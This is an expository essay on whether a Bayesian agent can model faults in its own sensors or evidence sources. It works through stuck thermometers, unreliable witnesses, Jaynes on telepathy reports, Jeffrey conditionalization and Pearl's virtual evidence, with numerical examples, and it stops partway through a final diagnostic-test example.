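# Can a Bayesian agent model corruption of its own observation channels?

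## Learning through a channel that may fail

A Bayesian agent holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. The agent may be a person, a machine, or the ideal reasoner of a philosophical argument. Its evidence may come through a sensor, a witness, or, for a machine that learns by trial and error, a reward signal (a number that scores how well the machine is doing). Anything that carries information from the world to the agent is an *observation channel*. Channels break and drift, and people tamper with them. It is not obvious that an agent with no other access to the world can allow for such failures using the same probabilities it uses for everything else.

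Suppose a gardener monitors a greenhouse from her kitchen. Her only instrument is a thermometer with a remote display, which shows 20 °C. The *fact* is the air temperature in the greenhouse, the *reading* is the number on the display, and her *belief* is the set of probabilities she assigns to possible air temperatures. While the thermometer works, the reading follows the fact, and she is right to base her belief on the reading. But if the thermometer is stuck, the display will show 20 °C whatever the air temperature is, and the seedlings can freeze while she grows more and more confident that they are warm.

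A sensor that works as designed can still leave the state of the world uncertain. In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) imagines building a robot with a camera-like eye and points out that a red cube under white light can produce the same signal as a white cube under red light, and a small cube nearby the same signal as a large one further away. The robot therefore needs some way of spreading its belief over the states compatible with the signal.

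The standard way uses three quantities. Suppose the gardener cares only about whether there is frost in the greenhouse. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to frost before looking, say 0.2. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the reading would come out as it did if the hypothesis were true. Say the display shows a temperature below zero on 90 per cent of frosty nights and on 5 per cent of the others. One night it does show a temperature below zero. Her *posterior*, the probability she should now give to frost, is the share of the total that comes from frosty nights:

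0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

The two likelihoods, 0.9 and 0.05, represent everything she thinks about the thermometer. If they are wrong, her belief can be badly off even if she does the arithmetic correctly.

Frost and no frost make up her *hypothesis space*, the set of possibilities among which she divides her probability. She could enlarge it by adding "the thermometer is stuck", but by this rule she cannot come to believe a hypothesis she left out, because a prior of zero gives a posterior of zero whatever the reading. Many results about Bayesian learning therefore assume *realizability*, which means that the agent's hypotheses include the process that actually produces the readings, along with any fault in the channel. Suppose the thermometer is neither sound nor stuck, but shows three degrees too many because it sits next to a warm battery. A gardener who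 considers only "sound" and "stuck" will drift towards whichever fits the readings better, and may become nearly certain of it even though both are false.

### Noise and corruption

Some channel errors do little lasting harm. *Noise* is error whose statistics the agent knows and which averages out over many readings. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gives an example in an exercise from his online chapter on probability, which includes the section *Changing your Mind; Conditioning*. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In this city, 85 per cent of the cabs are from the Green firm and 15 per cent are from the Blue firm. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests him under the conditions of that night and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time.

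The calculation is shorter with odds. Before the testimony, the odds of Blue against Green are 15 to 85. The witness is four times as likely to say "Blue" when the cab is Blue (0.8) as when it is Green (0.2), so the court multiplies the odds by 4 and gets 60 to 85, a probability of about 41 per cent for Blue. The cab is still more likely to be Green, although a fairly reliable witness says it was Blue. The multiplier, new odds divided by old odds, is the *Bayes factor*. It measures the strength of the evidence separately from the prior.

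If a second, equally reliable witness, whose errors are independent of the first's, also says "Blue", the odds go up by another factor of 4 and the probability of Blue rises to about 74 per cent. A third such witness raises it to about 92 per cent. Additional witnesses can make up for the unreliability of each one because their error rate is known and their errors are independent.

*Corruption* is channel error that is systematic, of unknown form, or deliberate, so more readings may not remove it. If the Green firm pays all three witnesses to say "Blue" whatever they saw, their testimony is equally probable whichever cab was there. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and a court that knows of the payments should keep its probability that the cab was Blue at 15 per cent. Without that knowledge, the court will calculate 92 per cent, as before, and more witnesses paid by the firm will raise the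 figure further.

An observation channel can be corrupted without an adversary. Suppose a gardener's thermometer sits beside a warm battery and reads three degrees too high. The average of a thousand readings is as wrong as the average of ten, but has a smaller apparent margin of error. This systematic error is not a problem if she knows its size, because she can subtract it. The difficulty begins when she does not know the error's size, its form, or that it exists.

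### Two rules for changing one's mind

The gardener and the court both used *strict conditionalization*. On learning a proposition E for certain, the agent replaces its probability for every other proposition A with the probability that A already had on the supposition of E:

new P(A) = P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

Conditionalization works as long as P(E) was above zero. In *Understanding Conditionalization*, Meacham (2015) explains that E's probability goes to 1 and the possibilities in which E holds keep their relative probabilities. He also argues that the rule is best understood as an ideal to aim at, like a description of perfect tournament chess, and not as guidance for reasoners with limited time and memory. This matters for what a Bayesian agent "can" do, because a real machine may handle a broken sensor badly for lack of the computing power to follow the rule, even if the rule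 itself gives good results.

The result depends on which proposition the gardener uses as E. If she uses "there is frost", her probability for frost becomes 1, as if the thermometer were infallible. If she uses "the display shows a temperature below zero", it becomes 0.82. The formula is the same in both cases and doesn't specify which proposition to use. It requires only that E be something she has learned for certain.

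Sometimes there seems to be no suitable proposition that the agent has learned with certainty. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey borrows an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell about a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. The listener is sure that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and thinks the two about equally likely. After a few words, the listener's probability that it is Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound caused this change, but hardly anyone could describe those features in a sentence and claim to believe it fully. Jeffrey argues that most everyday recognition, such as that of faces, handwriting or the smell of food, works this way and that there is nothing irrational about it.

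For such cases he proposed the rule now known as *Jeffrey conditionalization*. It starts from an *input partition*: a set of propositions E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, on which the experience bears directly. The experience moves the probabilities of these cells to new values q₁, q₂ and so on, the *input weights*, which add up to 1. The agent then works out the rest:

new P(A) = the sum over i of P(A given Eᵢ) × qᵢ

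As Meacham notes, Jeffrey's rule reduces to strict conditionalization when one cell has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 0, which is why most writers treat Jeffrey's rule as the more general of the two. Meacham thinks this depends on how the strict rule is formulated. Jeffrey's rule takes the cells and weights as given, and, as Schwarz complains, Jeffrey never explained how an experience determines them.

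Jeffrey's best-known illustration is a piece of cloth that someone looks at by candlelight. Retellings differ in their numbers, and Schwarz has a version with 0.6 for green and 0.4 for blue. A fuller one has three colours and asks whether the cloth will sell:

| Colour of the cloth | Probability before looking | Probability after looking | Chance of sale if it is that colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
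| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Before the look, the probability of a sale is 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. The observer has learned nothing about customers. The probability falls because violet cloth sells best and the observer now thinks the cloth is unlikely to be violet. The observer is still not certain of the cloth's colour, or of any statement about how it appeared.

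The sum is correct only if looking at the cloth doesn't change the figures in the last column, a condition Jeffrey calls *rigidity*. A blog post, *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, denies that colours alone are a suitable partition for cloth in dim light.

The cells can also be coarser than the possibilities the agent cares about. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) borrows an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern in which an object is red, blue, green or yellow. The prior probability is 0.4 for yellow and 0.2 for each of the other colors. After a quick glimpse in a dim room, the observer assigns probability 0.7 to "green or blue" and 0.3 to "red or yellow". The glimpse doesn't distinguish between the colors within either pair, so Jeffrey's rule preserves their prior ratios. Green and blue get 0.35 each, and yellow remains twice as probable as red, at 0.2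 and 0.1 respectively.

### Representing, detecting, acting

The question of whether an agent can "model" corruption of its channels combines three questions, and the gardener's case shows why they need separate answers.

In this example, the agent can easily represent the corruption. She splits each of her two hypotheses, frost and no frost, according to whether the thermometer is sound or stuck, and specifies how probable each reading is under each of the four combinations. If the thermometer is faulty, realizability requires that its actual fault be among those she has included.

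She can learn whether the corruption is present only if it would change the probabilities of her readings. Suppose a reliable heating system holds the greenhouse at exactly 20 degrees. A sound thermometer then shows 20 every morning, and so does one stuck at 20. Each reading is equally probable on both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is always 1. After a year of checking, she gives "stuck" the same probability as on the first day, even though her model included the fault.

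She may be able to act well in the meantime without settling whether the thermometer is stuck. If a night's extra heating costs £2 and reliably saves seedlings worth £500, it pays to heat whenever the probability of frost is above 0.4 per cent, and a modest suspicion that the thermometer is stuck could be enough to raise the probability above that threshold. Conversely, she may find the thermometer in pieces, be certain that it gives her no information, and still not know whether to heat, if the cost of heating is closer to the value of the seedlings and she has no other way to find out how cold it is.

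Writers have taken three broad views of how an agent should handle a channel that may fail. The first is that the agent should include the channel in its model, conditioning on the reading and treating the channel's state as another unknown. The second, Jeffrey's, is to give the evidence itself weights, so that experience can shift the agent's probabilities without making any proposition certain. The third is that the real fault may well be one that no hypothesis in the model describes, and that the agent needs safeguards that still work in that case.

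## First view: treat the reading as the evidence and the channel as one more unknown

The classical Bayesian answer to an unreliable sensor keeps strict conditionalization. The gardener conditions on what the display shows, never on the temperature itself, and gives probabilities to the thermometer's condition as well. (She could misread the display too, but this view treats her as certain of what it shows.)

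To do this she needs a *joint distribution*, which assigns a probability to every combination of a state of the world, h, and a condition of the channel, c. For each combination she also needs the probability of getting the reading r. Then:

P(h and c given r) = P(h and c) × P(r given h and c) / P(r)

Here P(r) is the sum of the numerator over all the combinations. She gets the probability of h alone by adding up the results over every condition of the channel, and the probability of c alone by adding them up over every state of the world. A single reading therefore revises her opinion of both the greenhouse and the thermometer. The same calculation determines how far she trusts the thermometer, so she needs no separate rule for distrust.

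### A thermometer that may be stuck

Let H be "the greenhouse is too hot", with a prior probability of 0.5. A sound thermometer reads high with probability 0.95 if H is true and 0.05 if it is false, and its errors are independent from one reading to the next. With prior probability 0.1, the thermometer is permanently stuck at high. The gardener thinks it is no likelier to stick in a hot greenhouse than in a cool one, and the temperature doesn't change while she takes her readings. After one high reading the sum looks like this:

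| Combination | Prior | Probability of a high reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, sound | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 |
| Hot, stuck | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 |
| Not hot, sound | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| Not hot, stuck | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 |

The products add up to 0.55, so the probability of H is (0.4275 + 0.05) / 0.55, or about 0.868. A gardener who was certain that her thermometer worked would have reached 0.95. The probability that the thermometer is stuck rises from 0.1 to 0.182, because a stuck thermometer would always read high, while a working one had only a 50% chance of doing so.

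For further high readings she multiplies by the same likelihoods again. After n of them:

P(H) = (0.45 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.05) / (0.45 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.45 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.10)

| High readings in a row | P(H) | P(stuck) | P(H) if she were certain the thermometer was sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.868 | 0.182 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.899 | 0.197 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.865 | 0.271 | above 0.999 |
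| 50 | 0.629 | 0.743 | above 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.513 | 0.974 | above 0.999 |

Her confidence that the greenhouse is too hot rises for two readings and then falls, although every reading has been high. The first two readings nearly eliminate the combination "not hot, sound", whose weight drops from 0.45 to about 0.001. After that, only "hot, sound" loses weight. A sound thermometer in a hot greenhouse fails to read high one time in twenty, so each further high reading reduces that combination's weight by 5 per cent and leaves the two "stuck" combinations unchanged. Fifty high readings in a row are certain if the thermometer is stuck, but have a probability of about 1 in 13 if it is sound and the greenhouse is hot.

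As "stuck" becomes more probable, the probability of H goes back towards 0.5, since a stuck thermometer's readings are equally probable whatever the temperature. If the gardener thought that thermometers stick more often in the heat, say with probability 0.15 when it is too hot and 0.05 when it isn't, a long run of high readings would take her probability of H to 0.75, because the thermometer's breaking would itself be evidence about the temperature.

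Repetition cannot settle H, and the Bayes factor shows how far it can go. For n high readings, the factor in favour of H is

(0.9 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.1)

The numerator is never more than 1 and the denominator is always more than 0.1, so the factor stays below 10. With even prior odds, the probability of H cannot exceed 10/11, about 0.909, however many high readings she takes. A better thermometer would hardly help. If it never made an error while sound, the first high reading would raise the probability to 0.909, and further high readings would leave it there. The limit comes from the 0.1 probability she assigned to "stuck", and only evidence that a stuck thermometer could not have produced will raise it. A second, independent instrument might supply that evidence.

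A thermometer permanently stuck at high never reads low, so a single low reading would also show that the thermometer is sound. Suppose that nine of ten readings are high and one is low. The low reading cancels one high reading, and each of the remaining eight multiplies the odds by 19, which makes them about 17 billion to one in favour of H. The gardener is therefore far surer of the heat after nine high readings and one low one than after ten high readings. This seemingly odd result follows from her assumption that a stuck thermometer never reads low, and she should be exactly as sure of the result as she is of that assumption. If stuck thermometers occasionally flicker to low, a low reading doesn't prove that the thermometer is sound, and the 17 billion figure no longer holds.

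### Reports of telepathy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied the same reasoning to human testimony. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability theory, he discusses a published experiment in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards. By chance alone, she would be expected to guess one card in five correctly, or 7,420 in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. According to the report, she guessed 9,410 correctly, which is 25.8 standard deviations above chance.

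Jaynes first compares only two hypotheses: pure chance, and a telepathic ability that makes her right 25.36 per cent of the time, the rate in the report. His formula makes the reported score roughly 10¹³⁶ times as probable under telepathy as under chance. His prior odds for extrasensory perception were about 10⁻¹⁰, so the resulting odds are 10¹²⁶ to one for telepathy, and a prior a million times smaller would make no practical difference. Jaynes still did not believe in telepathy, and he thought his disbelief was good Bayesian reasoning.

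Jaynes explains that he wasn't present at the experiment, so he could affirm only that someone had published these figures. The channel between Mrs Stewart's guesses and him could have failed in many ways. Somebody may have kept the records badly, or left out the days when she did poorly. She may have used a little mirror that nobody noticed, or the experimenters may have invented the whole thing. He calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and reckons one could think of about a hundred that are not too far-fetched.

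Suppose, as he does, that each kind of deception would produce the reported figures about as easily as real telepathy would. The likelihoods of telepathy and deception are then equal and cancel. Chance drops out because its likelihood is so small, which leaves:

P(telepathy given the report) ≈ P(telepathy) / (P(telepathy) + P(deception))

where P(deception) is the total over all its forms. Jaynes gives no figure for it, saying only that he finds each form likelier than telepathy. Put it at one in a thousand, for the sake of illustration. With his prior for telepathy, the report raises the probability of deception from 0.001 to about 0.9999999. It raises the probability of telepathy from one in ten billion to about one in ten million.

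Jaynes says that such reports have the "opposite effect" to the intended one. On his own assumptions that is a little too strong, because the probability of telepathy rises a thousandfold, the same factor as for deception. But deception had a much higher prior, so it ends up with nearly all the probability. A higher score would not change this, because it would only add evidence against chance, which had already been practically ruled out. The ratio between telepathy and deception would still be set by their priors, which the score doesn't affect, and the thermometer had a ceiling for the same reason.

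He denies that this is dogmatism, since he would accept telepathy if all the possible deceptions together were less probable than telepathy. But a reader with his prior would have to put the chance of any error, trick or fraud below one in ten billion, and it is hard to see how a single laboratory could persuade anyone of that.

Conditioning on the report protects a reader from being too easily impressed, but it can also make a careful person slow to believe, or even reject, a true claim from a source that might be unreliable. Jaynes recalls that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed meteorites as folklore, because stones falling from the sky seemed preposterous and witnesses were few. They changed their minds after the fall at Laigle in 1803, which left fragments for French scientists to study. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and G. L. Bretthorst found a way of estimating frequencies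 with resolution orders of magnitude better than the usual method's. Colleagues at first thought it likelier that the two were charlatans. Jaynes and Bretthorst won them over by giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

### Sensing as conditioning, and when it fails

With both the stuck thermometer and Mrs Stewart, somebody thought of the fault in advance and included it in the calculation by hand. Researchers in artificial intelligence wanted a general language in which a robot's designers could do this for any sensor. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 2018; preliminary version 1995) builds one on an existing logic of action, the *situation calculus*, in which a situation is the sequence of all the actions so far.

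The robot can decide to use its position sensor but cannot decide what the sensor will show. The model therefore treats sensing as one of many precise actions, each of the form "read x when the true position is y". The robot sees only x, so it cannot distinguish between precise actions that share an x. It gives a weight to each history it considers possible, and when a reading comes in, it multiplies each weight by the likelihood of that reading in that history. Its degree of belief in a statement is the share of the total weight on histories in which the statement is true.

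From these rules the paper derives the familiar formula:

new belief that the position is t = old belief in t × likelihood of x given t / (the same product summed over all positions)

So conditioning on the reading follows from a more general account of how actions change what an agent believes. In one of the paper's examples, a robot gives probability 1/2 to position 10 and 1/8 to each of 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its sensor is exactly right with probability 1/2, one unit too high with probability 1/4, and one unit too low with probability 1/4. A reading of 11 rules out 8 and 9 and leaves 4/7 for position 10, 2/7 for 11 and 1/7 for 12. The robot still favours 10 because 10 started with four times the probability of 11. After a second reading of 11, positions 10 and 11 are equally likely, at 4/9 each. A third would put 11 ahead, by 8/13 to 4/13. Repeated readings shift the robot's belief just as repeated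 reports from honest witnesses did in the cab accident example.

Bacchus and colleagues point out that the simple formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that the world does not change while the agent observes it. If the gardener has to open the greenhouse door to read the thermometer, she lets cold air in, and if she conditions on the number alone, she leaves out part of what she knows. In their model, she can account for this by letting sensing change the temperature as well as her beliefs.

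The second assumption is that the reading depends only on the quantity sensed, so that conditioning on a value is equivalent to conditioning on having observed it. In the paper's example of how this can go wrong, a room may or may not contain a book and its light may be on or off, with all four combinations equally probable. A robot's sensor can detect the book only when the light is on. If the robot detects the book, it should therefore assign probability 1 to the light being on. But if it conditions on "there is a book in the room", that probability stays at 1/2, because the robot has discarded the part of its evidence that concerns the conditions of observation.

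A sensor that may be stuck breaks the second assumption in the same way, because its reading depends on its own condition as well as on the temperature. The fix is to let the likelihood depend on both. The situation-calculus model allows this because a likelihood can refer to any feature of the situation. A situation is a whole history, so the likelihood can also refer to earlier readings and thus describe a sensor that lags or sticks after a particular sequence.

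Belle and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems*, extend the approach from discrete values to continuous quantities such as distance. Their robot measures its distance from a wall with a sonar whose errors follow a normal distribution. In one version, the variance of the error is 1 when the room is above freezing and 16 when it is below. Suppose the sonar has no average bias and the robot is already sure it is 5 units from the wall. A reading of 9 is then about 450 times as probable in a cold room as in a warm one, so the robot learns a good deal about the temperature from a distance reading. A reading of exactly 5 would be four times as probable in a warm room as in a cold one.

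The same framework can represent systematic error as the mean of the error distribution. Bacchus and colleagues set this mean to zero in their normal-distribution examples, which assumes an unbiased sensor, while Belle and Levesque leave it as a parameter. An agent that doesn't know the bias can treat it as another unknown.

Suppose a gardener is uncertain about both the temperature, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and a constant offset in her thermometer, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. With enough readings, she can learn the sum of the temperature and the offset as precisely as she likes, but her uncertainty about the temperature itself will never fall below about 0.95 degrees. If she had instead assumed that the offset was zero and that single readings scattered by 1 degree, ten thousand readings would have left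 her claiming to know the temperature to within a hundredth of a degree. Modelling the unknown offset doesn't make her any better at finding the temperature, but it gives her a realistic margin of error.

### What the agent has to supply

All of this requires a prior probability for every fault and a likelihood that specifies which readings the fault would produce, and the rule provides neither. In the situation-calculus models, the user writes both in as axioms. Bacchus and colleagues say that a sensor's error profile depends on the application. The objection is old in artificial intelligence. Belle and Levesque open their paper with a passage in which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who developed the situation calculus, complain that the information needed to assign numerical probabilities is not ordinarily available.

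Belle and Levesque reply that a logical language doesn't force the designer to pick one prior. The designer can state only what is known, such as a range, and the conclusions will be correspondingly loose. For the stuck thermometer, if the prior probability of "stuck" could be anything from 1 to 30 per cent, then the probability of H lies between 0.742 and 0.941 after one high reading, and between 0.706 and 0.984 after ten. The first ten readings therefore move Bayesians with different priors further apart, although people often say that enough data will bring them together. This happens because they disagree about how much evidence the readings provide. They would agree again only after a very long run of high readings, when all of them would be back near 0.5.

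The form of the fault matters at least as much as its probability. Suppose the prior for a broken thermometer is still 0.1, but a broken one reads high or low at random, with equal probability, instead of sticking at high. Ten high readings in a row would then be very unlikely from a broken thermometer, and the probability of H would be about 0.9998, compared with 0.865 before. After fifty high readings it would be practically 1, compared with 0.629. The readings and the prior probability of a fault are the same in both cases, so the gardener has to know how her kind of thermometer breaks to know which answer applies.

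## Second view: let the evidence itself be uncertain

The first view works when the agent has a reading that she can state and be sure of, such as a number on a display. Jeffrey's listener, who became fairly sure of hearing Gielgud, had no such reading, and experts can be in the same position. In *The Art of Learning*, Konek gives the example of a histopathologist, a doctor who studies tissue under a microscope. She looks at some stained cells and becomes fairly confident that they are a ductal cell carcinoma. Her training gives her good reason for her confidence, but she may not know which features of the cells caused it, so she has nothing to condition on.

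The sentence "it looks like carcinoma to me" doesn't capture everything she learned, though a defender of the first view could offer it as her evidence. It is true whether the resemblance is faint or unmistakable, and those two cases should change her confidence in the diagnosis by very different amounts. To capture everything, she would have to describe the look of the cells in far more detail than she can.

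With Jeffrey's rule, she starts from how the look changed her opinion, for example by raising her probability of carcinoma from 0.3 to 0.8. She then recomputes her other probabilities, such as the probability that the patient will need surgery.

Konek gives two conditions for using the rule. The agent must accept the 0.8 as her considered opinion rather than a passing mood, and rigidity must hold, meaning that the look must not change her opinion about surgery *given* each diagnosis. When both conditions hold, the rule's answer is the only one consistent with the probability calculus. In *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, Trpin (2019) summarises a betting argument for the same rule. If rigidity holds and she revises her beliefs in some other way, a bookmaker who knows no more than she does can offer her a series of bets that each seem fair to her but together guarantee a loss. Both arguments take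 the 0.8 as given.

### Where the weights come from

If the histopathologist had known before she looked that the microscope's lamp was failing, her probabilities should presumably have changed less. But Jeffrey's rule works equally well with an input of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.31, and it doesn't determine which she should use. She has to allow for the suspect instrument when she chooses the input, before she applies the rule.

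As Konek explains, this did not trouble Jeffrey. A pathologist learns to turn what she sees into sensible probabilities during her doctorate and in the laboratory, and he thought a formal theory of rationality should not prescribe that skill. The philosopher David Christensen objected that Jeffrey had left an important part of what justifies a belief outside the theory, and this part matters most for an agent with a doubtful sensor.

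In *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, Schwarz illustrates the gap with a man who looks at tea leaves and becomes convinced that the stock market will collapse. He had no earlier reason to think so, or to think that tea leaves predict markets. He can still follow Jeffrey's rule exactly by putting 0.95 on a collapse and recomputing his other probabilities. Ruling this out would require a function that takes an experience and the agent's prior beliefs and returns the input partition and the input weights, and the *input problem* is the problem of finding one.

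The simplest proposal attaches a fixed new probability to each experience, but this ignores what the person already knows. Suppose a glimpse of a cloth raises an undecided person's probability that it is green to 0.7. The same glimpse should not lower the probability to 0.7 for someone who has seen the cloth in daylight and is already 99 per cent sure that it is green. The new probability reflects all the person's evidence, old and new, so it cannot measure what the latest glimpse contributed. Wagner reports in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this point to Jeffrey in letters of the late 1950s.

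### A strength for each experience

In 1978 Hartry Field proposed attaching a *strength* to the experience instead of a final probability. With only two cells, green and not green, the experience multiplies the odds of green by a fixed Bayes factor. If the factor is 4, the same glimpse moves an observer who starts at 0.1 to about 0.31, one who starts at 0.5 to 0.8, and one who starts at 0.99 to about 0.998.

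For any number of cells, Field's version of Jeffrey's rule is:

new P(A) = (sum over i of Gᵢ × P(A and Eᵢ)) / (sum over i of Gᵢ × P(Eᵢ))

Gᵢ is the geometric mean of the Bayes factors between Eᵢ and each cell, including Eᵢ itself. In the two-cell example, G is 2 for green and 1/2 for not green, so their ratio is 4. Field wrote each Gᵢ as a power of *e* and interpreted the exponent as the direct effect of the stimulus on that cell.

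Daniel Garber identified the problem with this in 1980. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the cloth is green, then glances at it five times under the same candle and has the same experience each time. If each glance multiplies the odds by 4, they rise to 4, 16, 64, 256 and finally 1024 to 1. She is now 99.9 per cent certain that the cloth is green, though she has only repeated the same look in poor light.

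The court in the cab case could multiply the odds by 4 for each new witness because the witnesses' errors were independent. Five glances by the same candle share any colour distortion from its light, so the later glances should add almost no evidence. The gardener with the stuck thermometer avoided treating repeated readings as independent because her model included a fault common to all of them. In Field's law, the strength of the evidence depends only on the stimulus, so the law cannot represent a shared fault.

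### Two experiences in either order

Field's idea survived Garber's objection in another form, because it solves a puzzle about order. Suppose the gardener has no thermometer and judges by eye and ear. She begins with these probabilities (the figures are from an example that Wagner discusses, the greenhouse is not):

| | Heater on | Heater off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
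| No frost | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

She glances at the leaves through misted glass, and her probability of frost rises to 0.5. By Jeffrey's rule, her probability that the heater is on drops from 0.5 to about 0.452. Then she hears a faint hum, which raises her probability that the heater is on back to 0.5 and lowers her probability of frost to about 0.489.

If the hum comes first, it changes nothing, because her probability that the heater is on is already 0.5. The glance then moves her probability of frost to 0.5 and her probability that the heater is on to 0.452. She has had the same two experiences and given them the same weights, but she ends up with different beliefs because the order changed.

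Some philosophers counted this against Jeffrey's rule. Wagner thinks the worry was unjustified, because reaching the same final probability doesn't mean she learned the same thing. The hum multiplied the odds on the heater by 23/19, or about 1.21, when it came second, but by 1 when it came first, so in that order she learned nothing from it. If she instead keeps the Bayes factors fixed, at 7/3 in favour of frost for the glance and 23/19 in favour of the heater for the hum, then hearing the hum first raises the probability of the heater to about 0.548. The glance then brings frost to 0.489 and the heater to 0.5, the same as in the original order.

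By Field's formula, fixed Bayes factors are enough to make the order irrelevant. In 2002 Wagner proved that they are also necessary, given a condition on how the two partitions overlap. For any two cells of one partition, some cell of the other must have a positive probability of occurring together with each of them. The greenhouse meets this condition because all four combinations are possible.

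Jeffrey had tried a simpler measure, the ratio of the new probability to the old, but it fails in this example. If the gardener takes the ratios that the hum produced when it came second and applies them to her original probabilities, her new probabilities add up to 441/437, slightly more than 1. A given ratio is possible only for some priors, since a probability above one half cannot double. Wagner says that Jeffrey fixed the problem by rescaling but never discussed the matter in print.

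The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg used Wagner's theorem to argue against Jeffrey. If the order of two experiences should sometimes make no difference, and each experience bears on a fixed partition, then by the theorem each must have the same Bayes factors whether it comes first or second. That leads back to Field's law, which Garber had discredited, so Weisberg concluded that the input problem has no solution.

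Schwarz finds two gaps in this argument. First, the theorem doesn't apply to Garber's example, the case that refutes Field's law. Both glances in that example bear on the same partition, and the theorem's condition fails because no cloth is both green and not green. Second, the partition need not be fixed, since somebody who knows only the lamp or only the cloth learns about the other from a glance.

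Schwarz's own conclusion is little more encouraging, since he argues that the old probabilities and the new experience together do not determine the new probabilities. Suppose a first glance raises the probability that a cloth is green from 0.2 to 0.4, and an identical glance follows at once. Field's law would raise the probability again, to 0.64, though it should stay at about 0.4. But another person might have reached 0.4 by some other route, and for that person the same glance would be new evidence. The observer could tell these cases apart if she remembered exactly how the cloth had looked the first time, but then she would have the kind of precise observation sentence that Jeffrey's cases are supposed to lack. Schwarz admits that the argument isn't conclusive, but it seems right about an agent whose beliefs concern only cloths and lamps and include no history of what she has seen.

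Wagner answers Garber by dropping Field's link between the factor and the physical stimulus. The factor then measures what the observer learns, and a second glance from which she learns nothing has a factor of 1. This preserves the formula, but she can no longer use it to determine how much a glance should change her beliefs. To work out that the second glance adds nothing, she has to consider what the two glances have in common. Schwarz thinks that for cloth in dim light the cells would have to cover the lighting, the state of the observer's eyes and whether she is dreaming. Cells like these are about as hard to find as the observation sentences Jeffrey wanted to do without.

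### Virtual evidence

In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published the method of *virtual evidence*, which puts the strength of uncertain evidence into a form that machines can use. The agent supposes that some further event has occurred, whose probability depends only on which cell is true. She need not describe the event. She supplies its relative likelihoods, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, one for each cell, and then updates by strict conditionalization on it. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) gives the resulting formula, which is Field's with λᵢ in place of Gᵢ. Only the ratios of the likelihoods matter, so multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the result.

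To turn a Jeffrey update into virtual evidence, she divides each new probability by the old one. For the cloth seen by candlelight:

| Colour | Before | After | After ÷ before | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.333 | 56 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.833 | 20 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 3 |

The last column is the second-to-last column multiplied by 24. As a check, the products 0.30 × 56 = 16.8, 0.30 × 20 = 6 and 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 add up to 24, and dividing each by 24 gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 again.

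The two descriptions give the same result for this observer but not for others. Suppose her colleague has reason to give probability 0.8 to the cloth being violet, and gives 0.1 to each of the other colours. If he adopts her final weights, he drops violet to 0.05 and discards whatever reason he had. If he instead combines her likelihoods of 56:20:3 with his own probabilities, he takes account of her glimpse while keeping his own information, and gets 0.56 for green, 0.20 for blue and 0.24 for violet.

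Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, say that the two methods differ in how the evidence is specified. Jeffrey's method requires the effect of the evidence on the agent's beliefs, which depends on what she believed before, while Pearl's requires only the strength of the evidence. Pearl's method also makes distrust easy to express. An observer who suspects that the candle distorts colours can bring the three likelihoods closer together, and at 1:1:1 the glimpse doesn't change her beliefs. She must still decide how close to bring them, and recognise that a second glimpse by the same candle should not be given separate likelihoods.

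### "80 per cent sure the test was positive"

People who report uncertain evidence seldom explain which of the two things they mean. In *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, Bart Jacobs shows how much can depend on which one it is. In his example, 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test for it is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who don't. Someone looks at a patient's result in the dark and is 80 per cent sure that it is positive.

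A definite positive would put the disease at 18/117, or about 15.4 per cent, and a definite negative at about 0.1 per cent. Jeffrey's rule mixes the two in proportion to the weights:

0.8 × 0.154 + 0.2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.12

For Pearl's method, the glimpse has likelihood 0.8 if the result is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. If the patient has the disease, its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If not, it is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. Therefore:

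P(disease given the glimpse) = 0.01 × 0.74 / (0.01 × 0.74 + 0.99 × 0.23) ≈ 0.03

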